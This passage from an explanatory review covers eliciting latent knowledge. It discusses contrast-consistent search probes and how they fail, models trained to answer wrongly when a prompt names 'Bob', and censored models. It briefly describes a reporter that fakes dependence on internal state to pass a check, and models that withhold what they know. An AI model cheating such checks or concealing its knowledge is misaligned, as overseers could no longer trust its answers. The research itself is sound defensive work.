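| Reword the question when a thief has left a perfect fake | "gone" every time | "safe" every time | Only if someone knows about the fake |
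| Ask whether the diamond is missing, not whether it is there | yes becomes no | yes becomes no | No |
| Keep the theft but add a clue that viewers would notice | "gone" both times | "safe", then "gone" | Yes |
| Ask about a common misconception | the right answer | the popular answer | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues suggest the test with the added clue, which penalises a reporter that describes tampering when people could see it but not in a nearly identical case where they couldn't. In terms of safety, this changes which cases count as nearby, keeping the question and the fact the same but varying the evidence available to people. A human simulator that correctly reports the visible theft could then easily have been wrong, because it would have missed the same theft without the clue.

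A reporter might learn to look consistent under these checks too, without reporting what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues think such a strategy probably exists and might take less computation than honest translation, but they say their argument for this is far from watertight.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could cheat by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of several stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would change with the state without describing it. Finding that a readout changes when a hidden state is edited therefore doesn't show what the readout is reporting.

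The same ambiguity arises in ordinary probe training. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*'s game of allies and rivals, a probe trained only on allies couldn't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. Likewise, a probe trained where the true and popular answers always agree could be tracking either. On yes-or-no questions where the popular answer is always wrong, its AUCs for truth and popular opinion add up to 1, so an AUC of 0.9 for popular opinion means an AUC of 0.1 for truth.

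Training on both kinds of case removed the ambiguity in that game. Doing the same for human opinion requires correct labels for questions that people get wrong, but no such labels exist for the questions ELK is about.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to train a probe without labels, so that it can't copy labellers' mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann later tested this method. CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and adds "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make another, x⁻. The researchers run the model on both texts and save the hidden states. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word.

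The probe gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. The training loss is the sum of a consistency term, (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))², and a confidence term, the square of the smaller score. These examples show why the loss needs both terms.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
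| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could score 0.5 on everything, and without the consistency term, it could call everything false. The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave higher accuracy, which requires some labels, though they also describe a way to avoid needing them.

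They hoped that few features of a model other than truth would have this consistency. The table gives the average accuracy for five models, all now old, on ten datasets. The last column shows how much accuracy varied between prompts for the same dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Output, recalibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
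| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS was more accurate than the outputs and about half as sensitive to the prompt. However, the researchers trained CCS on all the prompts and centred the hidden states separately for each one, which corrects for any shift a prompt causes in all the states together. The result is therefore weak evidence that hidden states are steadier than answers, and it does not show how a fixed probe would do on a new wording. It also does not show that the probe found truth, since a probe for human opinion should vary little between prompts too.

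Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the recalibrated accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The outputs of most other models hardly changed. Starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if a model is able to judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it. A model could have the information needed to answer a question but never compute the answer, and CCS would then have nothing to find.

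### Other features that pass the test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve as low a loss as truth does. For example, suppose p(x⁺) is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and p(x⁻) is 1 − p(x⁺). The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

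The proof shows that such probes could exist, but not that training finds them or that they could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

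The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

In a subtler version, the model had to identify the topic of a text. According to the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not include her answer for that text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods stayed accurate.

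A paraphrase test would catch the banana probe if the rewording changed the last word. It would not catch the probe for Alice's opinion unless the rewording changed or removed her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the opinion probe could have been doing something simpler, such as checking whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

Their broader objection is that any coherent person's beliefs have the consistency CCS looks for. For example, someone who believes that cats are mammals denies that they aren't. Representing what various people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, so adding more consistency requirements to the loss may not single out the model's own view. One reply is that there might be few enough of these features for researchers to find them all and then work out which is the model's, but Farquhar and colleagues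 expect many, covering different political groups, cultures and famous people.

The experiments don't show how often this happens with ordinary prompts, because Alice's opinion was unusually prominent. But they refute the idea that consistency alone identifies truth. A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the states vary most, without requiring consistency, mostly agreed with CCS, which suggests that the loss had little effect on the result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the "Yes" and "No" difference has been removed.

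### A polarity-aware version

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested how CCS probes handle opposed statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a harmful statement and a safe one. Some pairs differed by a "not", while others used separately worded sentences, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields."

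The researchers followed each statement with "Yes" and with "No", giving four probe scores for each pair. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement's scores and u⁺ and u⁻ for the harmful one's. They combined these into two measures, both of which should be near zero:

- The contradiction index is s⁺u⁺ + s⁻u⁻, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.
- Polar consistency is half of (s⁺ − u⁻)² + (s⁻ − u⁺)², with a minus sign if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. It is near zero when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other to the same degree.

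For example, suppose each "No" score is 1 minus the matching "Yes" score. If s⁺ is 0.85 and u⁺ is 0.88, the contradiction index is 0.77. If s⁺ is 0.92 and u⁺ is 0.14, the index is 0.20.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the measures differed little between a dataset that used only negation and one that mixed negation with separately written sentences, by an average of 0.030 for polar consistency and 0.073 for the contradiction index. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", the differences were much larger, at 0.274 and 0.322. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. This is an improvement on the CCS probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's study, which had learned only to spot negation.

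The evidence for robustness to paraphrase is weaker. Those small differences are between averages for two datasets, so changes in individual items could cancel out. The two sentences about women as leaders also make different claims. The comparison covered only models whose probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5 percent accuracy at some depth. In the larger models, accuracy reached 75 percent in only 28 percent of layers.

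The measures test coherence rather than truth. In the researchers' simulated examples, a model that firmly accepts the safe statements has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, while one that firmly accepts the harmful statements has almost the same scores, 0.003 and 0.20. The accuracy figures do distinguish these two models, but they can't show whether a probe detects truth or what polite people say, because the safe statement in each pair is also the socially acceptable one.

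### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Farquhar and colleagues called for test cases in which researchers know both the truth and what else a probe might track. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice". For addition, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, as in 37 + 25 = 72. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 datasets.

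They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and applied them without retraining to prompts with Bob. If a probe had learned to predict the model's output, it would give Bob's wrong answers. In the middle layers, probes usually still gave the right answers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes predicted the model's output instead.

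In a harder test that resembled the vault more closely, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUC of 0.79, which closed 75 percent of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on Alice's correct answers (0.87).

Mallen and colleagues also tested varied wording on one of the base models, Mistral 7B. The table gives the share of the gap that three kinds of probe recovered on the harder test. In the "mixed" condition, each question used one of at least ten differently worded templates. The "mixed, same ending" condition added "Is the statement factually correct?" to the end of each.

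| Probe | One template | Mixed | Mixed, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference between average true and false states | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |

Mixing templates made CCS useless but hardly affected the two probes that used labels, so the information was still in the hidden states. It also didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the models' own outputs, so in this case the outputs were more robust than CCS. Paraphrase tests are worth running because they can show that a readout is unreliable, although passing them doesn't show that it tracks truth.

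The experiment separates truth from the model's output, but not from human opinion. Alice is a person who is always right, so a probe for what Alice would say would do as well as a probe for truth. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers and applied to Alice's prompts didn't follow the model's output either. The models apparently still represented Bob's view in contexts where they answered correctly, which gives some support to the worry that a model can represent several stable views at once.

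Mallen and colleagues also found a way to flag a problem without knowing the right answer. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on other questions differed from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of 0.95. In the vault example, a method like this might show people that they shouldn't trust the video, but not what happened to the diamond.

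### Elicitation work since 2025

Methods that don't use human labels have improved a great deal since CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report an algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that performs as well as training on human labels on three tasks: recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions and judging which replies are helpful. They also used it to turn the base version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 into a chat assistant that outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision. The algorithm may have recovered something that the human labels lacked, or it may only have avoided the labellers' careless errors. People can supply the right answers in all three tasks, so matching or beating their labels doesn't show how well the algorithm would work on questions that people can't answer.

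*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes with limited supervision generalise reasonably well across logical transformations and question-answering tasks. It identifies questions that people can't verify as the main difficulty for ELK. But negating or combining statements changes what a careful person would believe in the same way as it changes what is true, so success on these transformations has the same limitation as success on paraphrases.

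*MechELK* (2026) includes a score that directly measures how stable "knowledge directions" are when a question is reworded. The score averages the cosine similarity between the directions found for different paraphrases of each question, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction that tracks human opinion could score just as high. The framework's tests on TruthfulQA are more informative, because many people answer that benchmark's questions wrongly.

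Some models withhold information even though no experimenter trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that censor certain topics, and trains truthfulness probes on them. These models are a more realistic test than Bob, but they still test whether a probe can recover information that the model's output withholds, and people outside the censored setting already know the facts.

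*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses human opinion more directly. It trains a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, so that the model might later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model may learn to simulate a better-informed person, the same worry that Christiano and colleagues raised about better training data. However, comparing evaluators of different quality produces cases where the weaker evaluator's opinion differs from the truth, and probes need such cases for both training and testing.

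### An order of checks

Suppose someone finds that a model's answers change when she rewords her questions, and wants to know whether the model has better information than it prints. She can begin with the cheapest explanation and go on only if it fails:

1. Read the answer margin. On questions with known answers, she should check whether the margin ranks right answers above wrong ones, including under the wordings that cause errors.
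2. Recalibrate. If the ranking is good but the answers are bad, she should fit a new threshold for each wording, using separate questions.
3. Probe the hidden states. She should choose the layer and fix the probe before testing it on new wordings, and train a second classifier on the output scores with the same labelled examples. Any advantage the probe has over that classifier is the part that needs internal access.
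4. Test the probe where truth and human opinion part. Common misconceptions are the easiest source. Questions that experts answer correctly and most people don't are another.

Recalibration comes before probing because it can remove much of the apparent gap. In Burns and colleagues' results, CCS was 8.4 percentage points more accurate than the models' raw outputs, but recalibrating the outputs gained 4.4 of those points. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the gap left after recalibration was often even smaller. If the probe is informative and the margin is not, she has a concealed case and should go on to the fourth check.

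She should report the results of the fourth check separately, because an overall average can hide a failure. In an invented example, a probe for truth is right 90 percent of the time on every kind of question, while a probe for human opinion is right 90 percent of the time when people are right and 10 percent when they are wrong.

| Test set of 200 questions (invented numbers) | Probe for truth | Probe for human opinion |
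|---|---|---|
| People are right on 195 and wrong on 5 | 90% | 88% |
| People are right on 150 and wrong on 50 | 90% | 70% |
| People are wrong on all 200 | 90% | 10% |

The two probes are nearly indistinguishable on the first test set, and giving each question in twenty wordings would not change that.

If the probe fails the fourth check, she can add some misconceptions and their correct answers to its training data, then test it on misconceptions of another kind. A probe that learns from historical myths and then gets medical ones right has probably not just memorised a list of popular errors. It could still be tracking what the best-informed people believe rather than what is true, and she would have no way to tell which on questions that no one can answer.
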